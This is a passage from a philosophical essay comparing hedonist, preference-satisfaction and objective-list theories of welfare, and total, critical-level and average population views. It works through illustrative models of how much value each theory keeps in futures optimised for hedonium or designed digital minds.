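Pleasure and desire are also connected inside the mind. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that humans evolved to feel pleasure and pain where those feelings motivated behaviour that helped their ancestors reproduce. A hungry animal, for example, both wants to eat and enjoys eating. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, the essayist Brian Tomasik (2006) estimates that his own selfish preferences match his selfish desires for pleasure about 90% of the time. His examples of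 mismatches include a monk who fasts for two weeks for a higher calling, and people who would refuse to enter a blissful experience machine. Someone designing minds from scratch could make such mismatches common throughout a universe.

### From happy people to hedonium

The blog post *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues that hedonists aren't entitled to assume their ideal future would contain the enormous number of happy lives that people often imagine in a utilitarian future. At present, only creatures with lives feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more pleasure has to improve a life. A designer could instead remove parts of the life one at a time, whenever that freed resources for more pleasure.

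The earliest changes would be good on almost any moral theory. Human pleasures fade with repetition because of boredom and tolerance, and hunger limits how much we enjoy food. Shulman and Bostrom, who assume that suitable software can be conscious, suggest that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds and free them from pain. Such minds would also need no food, housing or medicine. After these changes, they could still have friends, memories and plans.

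Simulating friendships would take a lot of computation, though. *Why I Hope* compares a simulated society to *World of Warcraft*, an online game that slows down when more than about 50 players crowd together, because each player's computer has to keep track of all the others. If a thousand simulated people all know each other, each needs a mental model of the other 999, which makes 999,000 models. A thousand Robinson Crusoes, each alone on an island, would need models only of simple things like trees and rocks. Humans would be lonely there, but a designer who could set happiness directly could make the Crusoes as happy as anyone else.

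The next thing to go is the past. A simulation could run the moment when someone proposes marriage and hears "yes", then run it again, without ever simulating the years that led up to it. The person would have whatever sense of a shared history the moment needed, but there would have been no history. (A hedonist who does this must think that an identical repetition adds as much value as the original, which some deny.)

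A mind that lives one moment over and over doesn't need to form plans or revise its beliefs, so the designer can remove those abilities, and the mind's agency with them. Much of perception may be unnecessary too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a large part of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people.

*Why I Hope* raises the possibility of moments of pleasure that aren't part of any being that lasts through time. The most efficient source of pleasure might be an excitable butterfly's experience of sipping nectar from a marigold, repeated as often as the hardware allowed. Pleasure produced this way is called hedonium, and it involves no memory, agency or continuing self.

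The pleasure might also be far more intense than any human pleasure. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter affects its reproduction nearly as much per second. Shulman and Bostrom think evolution may therefore have given us pains that are stronger than our strongest pleasures. A designer could make pleasures as strong as our worst pains, or perhaps stronger than anything humans can feel.

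A hedonist has reason to take each of these steps only if it increases the pleasure per unit of resources, and some of them might not. Perhaps a being can't be conscious without a sense of itself as lasting through time, or can't feel pleasure without desires and beliefs. If so, the process would stop early, and hedonium would look more like a population of contented people. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say where it would stop. But evolution didn't optimise for pleasure, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if a human life were the most efficient way to produce it.

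*Why I Hope* argues that hedonists shouldn't take comfort in the possibility that pleasure requires a life. Someone who would reject the butterfly universe even if it were the most pleasant one doesn't think that pleasure is all that matters. Similarly, someone who would stop trying to raise GDP if it no longer made people better off doesn't value GDP for itself. This is a good test of whether someone is a hedonist, but it doesn't refute hedonism. A committed hedonist can say that the butterfly universe would be best, and that it seems empty to us because we imagine it from outside.

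People who fail the test may hold a view close to hedonism, on which pleasure counts only as part of a life. On this view, a universe of detached moments of pleasure would have no value. A hedonist would still see some value in a universe of happy lives, because the pleasure in them counts. The more pleasure hedonium would produce from the same resources, the smaller the share of the achievable value those lives would provide.

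### How much more efficient hedonium would be

The word *hedonium* comes from a 2012 blog post by the researcher Carl Shulman, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He used it to mean computing hardware optimised to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. EA Forum's *Hedonium* cites a broader definition from a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. It also lists a related word, *utilitronium*, which can refer to matter optimised for whatever a utilitarian thinks is ultimately valuable, including satisfied preferences.

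Shulman's post is also the source of the claim that hedonium would be "orders of magnitude" more important than hardware built for other purposes. He gives no exact figure or calculation for this. His reasoning has three parts, which affect the retained share differently.

He begins by pointing out that the Sun puts out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, with the whole planet intercepting only about one part in two billion of its light. This is a reason to expect much more of *something* in the future, but preference theorists could use the energy too. Next, he says that very efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems for much less energy than the animals need, but preference theorists could also use these computers. Finally, he says that designers could strip out whatever a conscious program didn't need in order to feel pleasure, and only this gives hedonists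 an advantage that others don't share.

If hedonium yields k times as much pleasure as the best universe of some other theory would from the same resources, the hedonist's retained share in that universe is 1/k, which is 10% if k is 10 and 0.1% if k is 1,000. Even if hedonium yielded vastly more pleasure than human bodies, we could infer little about k, because nobody optimising for satisfied preferences would use human bodies either.

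The numbers in Shulman and Bostrom's later paper don't help much with this comparison. They imagine that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. But this is only an illustration, and it compares digital minds with biological ones. They also think digital minds could probably run thousands of times faster than ours, and perhaps millions. But a faster mind needs more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to its speed, so extra speed mostly adds life per calendar year, not per joule.

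Simon Knutsson points out in a reply to Shulman that the claim about energy also leaves out how difficult it would be to make the optimised hardware and software, and the resources this would take. For a civilisation that lasted billions of years, designing hedonium once might take a negligible share of its resources, but manufacturing it might still take a significant share.

Hedonists who agree about everything in ethics might still build different universes because they disagree about the facts, and a factual mistake can lose as much value as a moral disagreement. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether a mind's capacity for welfare grows more slowly or more quickly than the resources it uses. If it grows more slowly, the best plan is to build vast numbers of tiny minds, and if more quickly, a few giant ones. They think it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were best. If tiny minds are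 ten times as efficient as giant ones and a hedonist fills the universe with giant ones, she loses 90% of the possible value by her own theory.

### Hedonists who disagree about pleasure

Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, might divide into more groups than the supporters of hedonium-1 and hedonium-2. Carlsmith asks what would stop them from splitting many times as they thought more carefully, but he doesn't try to estimate what each group would lose in another's ideal universe.

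Hedonists disagree about what makes an experience a pleasure. Taking a warm bath and solving a puzzle are both pleasant, but they don't seem to share a feeling. According to *response theory*, experiences are pleasures because of how we respond to them, for example by wanting them to continue. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen rejects this theory and defends *dimensionalism*, the theory that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary.

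If two hedonists define pleasure differently, the second's loss in the first's ideal universe depends on how much pleasure per unit of resources she thinks hedonium-1 contains. If they differ only over how to weigh calm against excitement, and the most efficient experience is fairly calm and fairly exciting, she might rate hedonium-1 at 95% of her own best. But if hedonium-1 is a strong signal on Moen's hedonic dimension in a mind that can't respond to anything, a response theorist would say it contains no pleasure at all. In both cases, the two definitions look similar and agree about ordinary pleasures such as a warm bath.

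An older disagreement among hedonists falls between these extremes. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, notes that on some Epicurean views the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so nothing can feel better than perfect contentment. Suppose an ecstatic mind takes ten units of resources and a merely content one takes one. An ordinary hedonist assigns 1,000 units of pleasure to the ecstatic mind and 10 to the content one, which is 100 per unit of resources for ecstasy and 10 for contentment. An Epicurean who adds up value across minds assigns 1 to each, which is 0.1 per unit of resources for ecstasy and 1 for contentment. Each therefore gets 10% of the maximum possible value from a universe optimised for the other's view, although both are hedonists and neither universe contains any pain.

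### Which satisfied preferences count

Versions of the preference view differ even more sharply. The philosophers Greaves and Lederman describe a standard objection to the simplest version, that people want many things that don't seem to affect their own wellbeing, such as a charity's success. Preference theorists often respond by counting only some preferences, or by counting what a person would want if she were better informed. When technology allows people to create new beings with new wants, it matters more whether creating a preference and then satisfying it does any good.

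Some people think that only the preferences of existing beings count. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On this view, the best universe is one where those alive now get as much of what they want as possible, and distant galaxies matter only if somebody alive now cares what happens to them. If the hedonist's machines turn all matter, including the Earth, into hedonium, they frustrate nearly all those wants, so the result is about as bad as extinction. Few people hold the strict form of this view, because it also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

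If new preferences do count, we can satisfy them with the fewest resources by choosing them carefully. The philosopher Alexandra Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference so that the two match. Changing an existing person's preferences often seems like cheating, but the designer of a new mind has to give it some preferences. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and a mind that wants someone to press a particular red button at least once. The universe already satisfies the first preference, so the only resources needed are those for running a mind that has it.

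The philosopher Luca Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, considers four ways to calculate a person's wellbeing from her desires. Let D be the strength of a desire and S the degree to which it is satisfied, from 0 to 1. Leaving aversions aside, his four formulas are:

- Totalism: the sum of D × S
- Proportionalism: the sum of D × S, divided by the sum of D
- Differentialism: the sum of D × S, minus the sum of D × (1 − S)
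- Antifrustrationism: minus the sum of D × (1 − S)

If a person's desires are already fixed, satisfying one of them is an improvement under all four formulas, so the formulas have similar implications for how to treat that person. They have very different implications for which minds a designer should create. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources. A small mind uses one unit and can have one desire, while a large mind uses 100 units and can have about 1,000. Every desire has a strength of 1, and the value of a universe is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone in it.

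| Universe | Totalism | Proportionalism | Differentialism | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 small minds, each with one satisfied want | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 100 large minds, each with 1,000 satisfied wants | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 100 large minds, each with 1,000 satisfied and 100 frustrated wants | 100,000 | 91 | 90,000 | −10,000 |

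Proportionalists and totalists both believe that wellbeing consists in getting what you want, but they measure it differently. A proportionalist looks at the share of a being's wants that are satisfied, and would build the small minds because a being with one satisfied want is already as well off as possible. A totalist counts the satisfied wants, and would build the large ones. The proportionalist's universe has 10% of the value of the best possible universe by the totalist's measure, while the totalist's has only 1% by the proportionalist's.

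In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), the philosopher Christoph Fehige defends antifrustrationism, the view that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and an unsatisfied preference is worse than either. Any universe without frustrated preferences is therefore among the best possible, whether it is empty or full of contented minds. This includes a universe of hedonium, if hedonium has no preferences. The retained share is undefined here, but an antifrustrationist would lose nothing if the future were optimised for hedonism. A hedonist could lose everything if it were optimised for antifrustrationism, which gives no reason to prefer hedonium to an empty universe.

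Hemmerich thinks antifrustrationism is implausible. For example, a prisoner who longs to be free could either escape through a tunnel, with a small risk of failure, or take a pill that is certain to remove her longing. If all that matters is her own wellbeing, antifrustrationism favours the pill. It also implies that a wonderful life with one weak unsatisfied desire is not worth living, a conclusion that Fehige accepts. The philosopher Peter Singer has suggested avoiding this by adding a fixed positive amount to each life, though he concedes this seems ad hoc. If wellbeing is summed over everyone, each new being with no frustrated wants would then add that amount, so the best plan would be to create as many such beings as possible.

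The other three formulas have a different problem, which gives Hemmerich's paper its title. They imply that you become better off by forming a desire that is already satisfied, such as the desire that 1 + 1 equal 2. Some people might object that nobody has such desires, but Hemmerich recalls that when a friend at school told him about a beautiful mathematical identity, he wanted it to be true, which it already was.

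A preference theorist could refuse to count desires that are satisfied from the start, but a designer could easily get around that rule by waiting a second before granting the wish of the mind that wants someone to press a red button. The theorist could also require that a desire be reasonable, or that the being endorse having it, but Shulman and Bostrom think designers could meet most such conditions with close analogues of human desires for love, knowledge and achievement. Counting only desires that are difficult to satisfy would exclude minds that are so easily satisfied, but it is hard to explain why difficulty matters without treating achievement as good in itself, which is an objective-list view.

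Preference theorists also disagree about whether the world has to match the preference or whether it is enough for the being to feel satisfied. On the usual view, the world has to match. Tomasik gives the example of reading a friend's private diary, which frustrates the friend's preference even if she never finds out. Likewise, someone who wants a loyal friend but has a scripted imitation doesn't have what they want, even if they never notice. An ideal simulation might therefore satisfy far fewer of existing people's preferences than it seems to. For designed minds, the condition is easy to meet. A mind designed to want there to be at least fourteen stars already has what it wants, and two digital minds that want each other's friendship can have a real one even if they meet in a virtual room.

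Every version of the preference view that adds up wants has difficulty comparing their strength across minds. The scale of a value function is defined by gambles that relate one agent's wants only to each other, so a theorist needs another rule to compare agents. Shulman and Bostrom discuss rules that give every agent equal weight. Under such a rule, a thermostat would count as much as a person if it were an agent, and a totalist would have reason to build the smallest possible agents, much as the proportionalist does. A theorist could instead weight wants by the emotions that accompany them, which would bring the preference view closer to hedonism.

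### Two designs compared

Suppose designers are choosing between two minds, and the preference theorist is a totalist. A bliss mind feels intense pleasure and wants very little. A goal-achieving mind has a great many wants and satisfies them, but feels almost nothing when it does. The numbers are invented.

| Yield per unit of resources | Pleasure | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss mind | 100 | 1 |
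| Goal-achieving mind | 1 | 100 |

A hedonist would use all resources for bliss minds. The preference theorist would get 1 unit of satisfaction per unit of resources instead of 100, so her retained share is 1%. If she chose instead, the hedonist would also retain 1%. The amount of resources makes no difference, because it multiplies the top and the bottom of each fraction equally. (A universe divided equally between the two designs would give each theory 50.5%, but neither would choose it.)

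Moorhouse and MacAskill have these losses in mind when they compare a future full of "happiness machines" with a future of rich lives. They write that anyone who thinks only experience matters might see the rich lives as a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported happiness machines.

The result depends heavily on the two 1s in the table. In humans, achieving a goal usually feels good, and if the goal-achieving mind produced 40 units of pleasure, the hedonist would retain 40%. But there is a reason to expect a low number, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that optimisation removes anything that uses resources and doesn't count towards the target. If making success feel good takes any computation, a preference theorist who cares only about satisfaction will leave the feeling out.

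She might even leave out consciousness. Shulman and Bostrom note that if a preference is just part of a useful explanation of goal-directed behaviour, digital minds can have preferences even if they feel nothing. A future without consciousness would contain nothing the hedonist values. Tomasik is inclined to restrict preferences mainly to conscious agents, which would keep some experience in the universe, but it wouldn't have to be pleasant. His example of a strange preference is an alien species' overriding goal of computing digits of pi.

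### Could one design serve both theories?

The strongest objection to the table is that its first row describes something impossible. Pleasure may simply be experience that a being wants for its own sake. If so, a mind in bliss must have a strong, satisfied preference for its experience, and the bliss mind produces 100 units of satisfaction as well as 100 units of pleasure.

Tomasik gives some support for this idea. People with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't find it unpleasant, and he doesn't think such pain is very bad. Ordinary pain seems to be bad partly because we want it to stop. He suggests that pleasure might likewise be the satisfaction of a basic, unspoken kind of preference. But he also mentions evidence against this view. Liking and wanting appear to be different systems in the brain, and people with electrodes in their brains may want more stimulation without enjoying it.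 This evidence shows most clearly that wanting can occur without pleasure. The reply depends on the claim that pleasure can't occur without wanting, and the evidence on that claim is less direct.

If the reply is right, the preference theorist loses nothing in the hedonist's universe, since bliss minds and goal-achieving minds both yield 100 units of satisfaction. But because she is indifferent between the two designs, she might build goal-achieving minds, and the hedonist would then still retain only 1%. The theories agree only if something breaks the tie in favour of bliss.

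The tie is also fragile because, even if pleasure is defined as a kind of satisfied preference, other kinds may yield more satisfaction from the same resources. A want for a pleasant experience requires an experience, but a want for fourteen stars may not. If minds that feel nothing can produce 1,000 units of satisfaction per unit of resources, the preference theorist will build those. The hedonist's universe then has only 10% of the value she could achieve, and hers has no value to the hedonist.

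If the preference theorist counted only preferences whose satisfaction a being consciously feels, in proportion to how good it feels, the two optima would coincide, but mainly because she had become a hedonist. Tomasik reports that Singer, once a prominent preference utilitarian, changed his mind in this way, moving towards the hedonism of the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick and coming to believe that only consciously experienced events matter.

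A different version of the reply makes no claim about the nature of pleasure. Designers could build minds that feel bliss and want only to go on feeling it. These minds would have everything they wanted without being deceived, because they want an experience and really have it. Suppose giving a bliss mind this want takes a little extra computation, so the new design yields 95 units of pleasure and 95 units of satisfaction. According to each theory, a universe of these minds is 95% as good as the best one.

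This proves that a universe can be nearly ideal for both theories, but not that either theorist would build it. The hedonist would remove the extra want because that raises pleasure from 95 units to 100, and the preference theorist would still choose goal-achieving minds, so the retained shares stay at 1%. The shared design becomes the optimum for both only if the extra want causes no loss, or if each theorist cares a little about the other's good. Suppose the hedonist gives each unit of satisfaction a weight w relative to a unit of pleasure. The plain bliss mind is then worth 100 + w and the shared design 95 + 95w, so the shared design is better when w is greater than 5/94, or about 5%. The same weight on pleasure would be enough for the preference theorist.

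A hedonist who is certain that only pleasure matters gives preference satisfaction no weight, so even a tiny saving in computation is a reason to leave it out. If she is only 95% sure, her doubt doesn't automatically give preference satisfaction any weight, because how she should act on that doubt is a separate question.

The shared design also appeals to only some preference theorists. Totalists would be content with it because they count manufactured wants. Antifrustrationists would find it no better than an empty universe, and anyone who counts only the preferences of existing people would see no reason to create it. Hemmerich's objection also applies, since the mind's one desire is satisfied from the moment it forms.

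### What would be missing according to objective-list views

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that someone with an objective-list view might regard the happiness-machine future as losing "almost everything of value". The machines have no knowledge, friendships or meaningful autonomy, and they never grow. The shared design lacks these goods too, because wanting your own bliss doesn't provide them. If most list theorists count pleasure as a good, most of them can't say that hedonium contains nothing valuable. Whether it lacks almost everything of value depends on how they combine the items on their lists.

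An objective list theorist who simply adds up the value of her goods may have no objection to hedonium. If the goods trade off at a constant rate, she would put all resources into whichever good produces the most value per unit of resources, and if that is pleasure, her best universe is hedonium. To reject hedonium, she must hold either that some other good produces much more value per unit of resources, or that the goods depend on each other, so that pleasure is worth little in a life without knowledge. People who are horrified by hedonium probably think the goods depend on each other, even if they describe them as separate items on a list.

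How good the preference theorist's universe is on a list view depends on what the minds in it want. A mind whose only wish is for fourteen stars achieves nothing, and its satisfaction can't make up for this, because objective goods require some external standard of success. Minds that pursue difficult goals could achieve more. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, on which the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. On that account, even the aliens who compute pi might achieve a great deal, although many list theorists would say that the digits aren't worth knowing.

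List theorists who optimised for the goods on their list would face the same question that hedonists face about memory and the self. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship may consist of simpler parts, such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of interaction, and that designers could reassemble these in the most efficient form. Digital minds might then sustain more, deeper and far longer friendships than any human could. But someone who values friendship may not agree that the reassembled version is friendship, and if it isn't, a universe full of it could have almost as little value to her as one full of hedonium.

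## Total, critical-level and average views of population

Two hedonists who agree about what pleasure is and how to produce it could still build different universes if they disagree about how many beings should share the resources. Population ethics is the study of how good outcomes are when the number of beings in them can vary. Its theories start from a number for each being's lifetime welfare, which can come from hedonism, a preference theory or a list theory. A life with zero welfare is *neutral*, meaning it is as good as a life with no experiences. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below zero are not.

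### Four formulas

Suppose a population has N members and their average welfare is W. The main views give it these values:

- Total view: N × W
- Critical-level view: N × (W − c), where c is a fixed positive level
- Average view: W
- Variable-value view: f(N) × W, where f(N) rises as the population grows but never passes some limit

The critical-level formula is the same as subtracting c from each life's welfare and adding up the results, so an extra life makes the outcome better only if its welfare is above c. A variable-value view is a compromise between the total and average views. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) describes a version by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng in which f(N) = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(N−1), with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.9, the first person adds 1 to f(N), the second adds 0.9 and the third adds 0.81, and f(N) never reaches 10. This version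 is close to the total view when there are few people and to the average view when there are many.

If every option contains the same number of people, all four formulas rank the options in the same order. The choice of formula therefore makes no difference to whether a painful disease should be treated, as long as the treatment doesn't affect how many people ever live. It can make a difference to whether someone should have a child. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a parent with a disabled child can spend money on that child, who then has a welfare of 5, or have a second child and spend the money on the second. In that case the first child has 0 and the second has 6. The parent has 6 either way. The total is 11 with one child and 12 with two, so the total view favours two. On a critical-level view the values are 11 − 2c and 12 − 3c, so one child is better if c is more than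 1. The average view also favours one child, by 5.5 to 4.

The total and critical-level values of a population differ by cN, where c is the critical level and N is the number of beings. When N is fixed, this difference is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. When designers can choose N, the critical-level view's subtraction of cN gives them a reason to build fewer beings with more welfare each.

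### Why subtract anything?

Parfit's *repugnant conclusion* is the best-known objection to the total view. However good the lives in a population are, the total view ranks some much larger population higher even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, 10 billion people at a welfare of 100 total 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people at a welfare of 1 total 2 trillion. Arrhenius, paraphrasing Parfit, imagines the second group working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak. On a critical-level view with a critical level of 5, the first population is worth 950 billion and the second −8 trillion.

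The average view also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it makes the value of a choice depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) adds the ancient mathematician Euclid to Parfit's example of a parent choosing between having one child and two. If Euclid's welfare was 4, average welfare is 5 with one child and 4 with two, so the average view favours having one. If his life was terrible, with a welfare of −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, and the view favours having two.

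Blackorby and colleagues want to rule this out with *existence independence*, the condition that when we compare two outcomes, we can ignore anyone who exists and is equally well off in both. In their example, space colonists who have lost contact with Earth for ever shouldn't need to know how many people live there to decide what is best for the colony. Together with a few basic conditions, such as impartiality between people, existence independence leaves only critical-level views (including the total view, where c is zero, and versions that give extra weight to the worse off). Anyone who also rejects the repugnant conclusion must then make c positive. The earlier *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) derives critical-level views from a related condition, that the welfare of the dead makes no difference to which option is better.

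A positive critical level has its own unwelcome result, which Arrhenius named the *sadistic conclusion*. On such a view, it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than people whose lives are worth living. If c is 30, adding four people with a welfare of 10 contributes 4 × (10 − 30) = −80, while adding one person with a welfare of −30 contributes −30 − 30 = −60. A stronger form of the conclusion also follows: for any population of suffering people, however large and however badly off, the view ranks some population of worthwhile lives below it.

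Blackorby and colleagues accept this drawback. They point out that a critical-level view says adding lives below the critical level is bad, so we shouldn't be surprised if adding enough of them is very bad. They also argue that if some available option has average welfare above the critical level, the best option won't have this problem, so the problem won't affect what we ought to do. They constructed a "restricted" critical-level view that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, but on that view Euclid matters again, and they prefer the original.

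The second argument is sound for someone choosing a future, but it doesn't help someone who has to live with another person's choice. Everyone has welfare above c in the critical-level view's optimum, but not necessarily in the total view's optimum.

Switching to some other view of population is unlikely to remove these costs altogether. Arrhenius proved that any view that ranks all possible populations by welfare must have at least one of three unwelcome implications if it satisfies three modest conditions. The implications are the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, and the claim that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. The conditions are:

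- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
- If adding some people who are worse off than everyone else is bad, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad.
- For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with lives barely worth living.

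### How many beings should share the resources?

Suppose a civilisation divides R units of resources equally among N beings. Each being gets r = R/N units, and its welfare is ln(r), the natural logarithm of its share. A being with one unit has a neutral life, and each further unit of welfare takes more resources than the last. This is a simple model of diminishing returns, not an estimate of what digital minds would be like.

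On the total view, the value of the universe is

N × ln(r) = R × ln(r)/r

Total value is highest when the derivative of ln(r)/r, which is (1 − ln(r))/r², equals zero. This happens at r = e, or about 2.72 units per being, which gives everyone a welfare of 1. The universe then contains R/e beings, and its total value is also R/e.

On the critical-level view, the value is

R × (ln(r) − c)/r

The derivative is now zero when ln(r) = 1 + c, so each being gets e^(1+c) units and has a welfare of 1 + c, which is 1 above the critical level. The value of this universe is R/e^(1+c).

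We can now work out each view's retained share. On the total view, the critical-level universe is worth R(1 + c)/e^(1+c). Dividing by R/e gives

(1 + c) × e^(−c)

On the critical-level view, the total view's universe is worth R(1 − c)/e. Dividing by R/e^(1+c) gives

(1 − c) × e^c

The amount of resources has cancelled out of both.

| Critical level c | Size of the critical-level population, relative to the total view's | Total view's retained share in the critical-level optimum | Critical-level view's retained share in the total optimum |
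|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 37% | 74% | 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 41% | −739% |

When c is small, both views lose a fraction of about c²/2, so halving the critical level cuts the loss by about three quarters. At a critical level of 0.1, the two universes differ in size by a tenth, but each view loses only 0.5%.

The loss grows quickly as c rises, and it isn't symmetric. The critical-level optimum always achieves a positive share of the value possible on the total view, because everyone in it has a good life, though there are too few of them. But every being in the total view's optimum has a welfare of 1, so if c is 2, each makes the universe worse by 1 unit on the critical-level view, despite being glad to be alive. A critical-level utilitarian would prefer an empty universe, or even one with a quarter as many beings, each with a welfare of −1, which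 is an instance of the sadistic conclusion. Each of those beings counts for −3, so that universe is only three quarters as bad.

A critical level of 2 may not seem extreme today. If a typical human life now has a welfare of 10 (an invented figure), creating one more such life is good on both the total and critical-level views, which differ only on lives with welfare between 0 and 2. Few people today have to decide whether to create many beings in that range. A total utilitarian with advanced technology would deliberately create them, because spreading resources more thinly raises the total until welfare per life falls to 1.

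The figure of −739% depends on welfare being logarithmic in resources. If welfare is instead √r − 1, one unit is still enough for a neutral life and the total view's optimum still gives everyone a welfare of 1, but the critical-level view's retained share there is 1 − c². At a critical level of 2, this is −300%. On any curve, the share turns negative when c exceeds the welfare of beings in the total view's optimum. We would need to know how welfare depends on resources in designed minds to say whether that threshold is low or high.

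Giving extra weight to the worse off can favour a larger population. Prioritarians, like total utilitarians, add up a value for each life, but they think a gain matters more if it goes to someone with less welfare. If a prioritarian values a life with welfare w at 1 − e^(−w), the best universe in the logarithmic model gives each being 2 units of resources and a welfare of about 0.69, so it contains more beings than the total view's best universe. It achieves 94% of the maximum possible value on the total view, while the total view's best universe achieves 93% of the maximum on the prioritarian view.

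Some philosophers replace the critical level with a range. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* explains that on such views, adding a life with welfare within the range makes the new population incommensurable with the old one, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. In the logarithmic model with a range from 0 to 2, a universe is unbeaten if all its beings have the same welfare and that welfare is between 1 and 3. The largest of these universes has more than seven times as many beings as the smallest. The total view's optimum is one of them, yet it isn't better than an empty universe. The retained share is undefined here because some futures are incommensurable.

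### When both views build the same universe

The views have different optima in the logarithmic model because designers can trade welfare per being against the number of beings. Suppose instead that a conscious mind needs 5 units of resources to run and has a welfare of 10, that a mind with fewer resources feels nothing, and that extra resources don't increase its welfare. R units can then support R/5 minds, which are worth 10 × R/5 on the total view and 8 × R/5 on a view with a critical level of 2. Each mind adds a different amount of value on the two views, but the best universe on both has as many minds as possible, so each view's optimum achieves 100% of the value possible on the other.

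This holds for any critical level c below 10. If c is above 10, a critical-level utilitarian would leave the universe empty, and a total utilitarian would get none of the value they could have had. The two views also nearly agree when the jump in welfare is less sharp. If welfare rises steeply until a mind uses a certain amount of resources and then almost stops rising, both utilitarians will build minds that use about that amount.

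If larger minds produce more welfare per unit of resources, the total and critical-level views both favour giant minds. If welfare is exactly proportional to resources, the total view is indifferent between one giant mind and a trillion tiny ones, but the critical-level view favours the giant because it subtracts the critical level once for each mind. If a total utilitarian were in charge, a critical-level utilitarian might lose nothing or might get a universe of tiny minds below the critical level, depending on how the total utilitarian breaks the tie.

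### One subtraction per life or per moment

Critical-level views usually apply to lifetime welfare, so they subtract c once for each life. This makes the length of a life matter in a way that it doesn't on the total view. Suppose each happy day adds 1 unit of welfare, and two universes each contain 30 million happy days, one spread over 1,000 long lives and the other over 30 million lives that last a day each.

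| View | 1,000 lives of 30,000 days | 30 million lives of one day |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 30 million | 30 million |
| Critical level of 1,000 per life | 29 million | about −30 billion |
| Critical level of 0.1 per day | 27 million | 27 million |

On the per-life view, each of the 30 million one-day lives is worth 1 − 1,000 = −999, even though the days could feel exactly alike in the two universes.

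The effect of a per-life critical level can therefore be large or negligible, depending on how long lives last. In the logarithmic model, let a being's welfare each day be the logarithm of the resources it uses that day, and suppose all lives last T days. A critical level of 1,000 per life is then 1,000/T per day, which takes the place of c in the earlier table. If lives last 10,000 days, or about 27 years, c is 0.1 and the total view's optimum retains 99.5% of the value achievable on the critical-level view. The share falls to zero if lives last 1,000 days and to −739% if they last 500.

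If designers can extend lives at no cost, a critical-level utilitarian will make them as long as possible. The amount subtracted for each life, averaged over its days, then approaches zero, and the number of minds alive at any time is almost the same as a total utilitarian would choose. The total utilitarian doesn't care how long the lives are, so she would lose almost nothing in this future. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the benefit of extra years may shrink as a life gets longer. In that case a total utilitarian would prefer to replace old minds with new ones, and she would lose most of the value she could have had if the future held only a small population of very long-lived beings.

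Subtracting the critical level once per life also requires deciding where one life ends and another begins. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, imagines a machine that replaces some of a man's cells, and so some of his beliefs and intentions, with those of a woman who has never existed. The man has a welfare of 5 before he enters the machine, and whoever comes out has a welfare of 4 afterwards. The critical level is 4. If the machine changes almost nothing, there is one life, worth 5 + 4 − 4 = 5. If it changes everything, there are two lives, together worth (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1.

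Between these settings there is presumably a point at which replacing a few more cells turns one life into two. At that point the outcome's value falls from 5 to 1, so it goes from being better than an ordinary life with a welfare of 8 (worth 4) to being worse than one with a welfare of 6 (worth 2). Thornley shows that this problem remains even if a life's welfare isn't the sum of the welfare of its parts. A supporter of critical levels could reply that the difference between one life and two is important, so we should expect a large fall. Thornley thinks we should doubt that so much depends on this difference once we see how few cells and memories it can take to make it. People who edited, merged and copied digital minds would run into such cases all the time.

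Phasing in the second subtraction, so that each of the machine's 1,000 settings takes off another 0.004, would avoid the sudden fall. Lowering the critical level would too, though it would also bring the view closer to the total view. Setting a critical level for each moment avoids the question, because it then doesn't matter whose moments they are.

But a critical level set per moment counts some days as bad even though they are worth living. Suppose the level is 0.1 per day and someone expects a welfare of 0.05 on each of her remaining days. She has reason to go on living, but on this view the outcome would be better if she died painlessly tonight. Blackorby and colleagues apply their principles only to whole lives because, if applied to single periods, the principles may recommend killing people whose lives are worth living.

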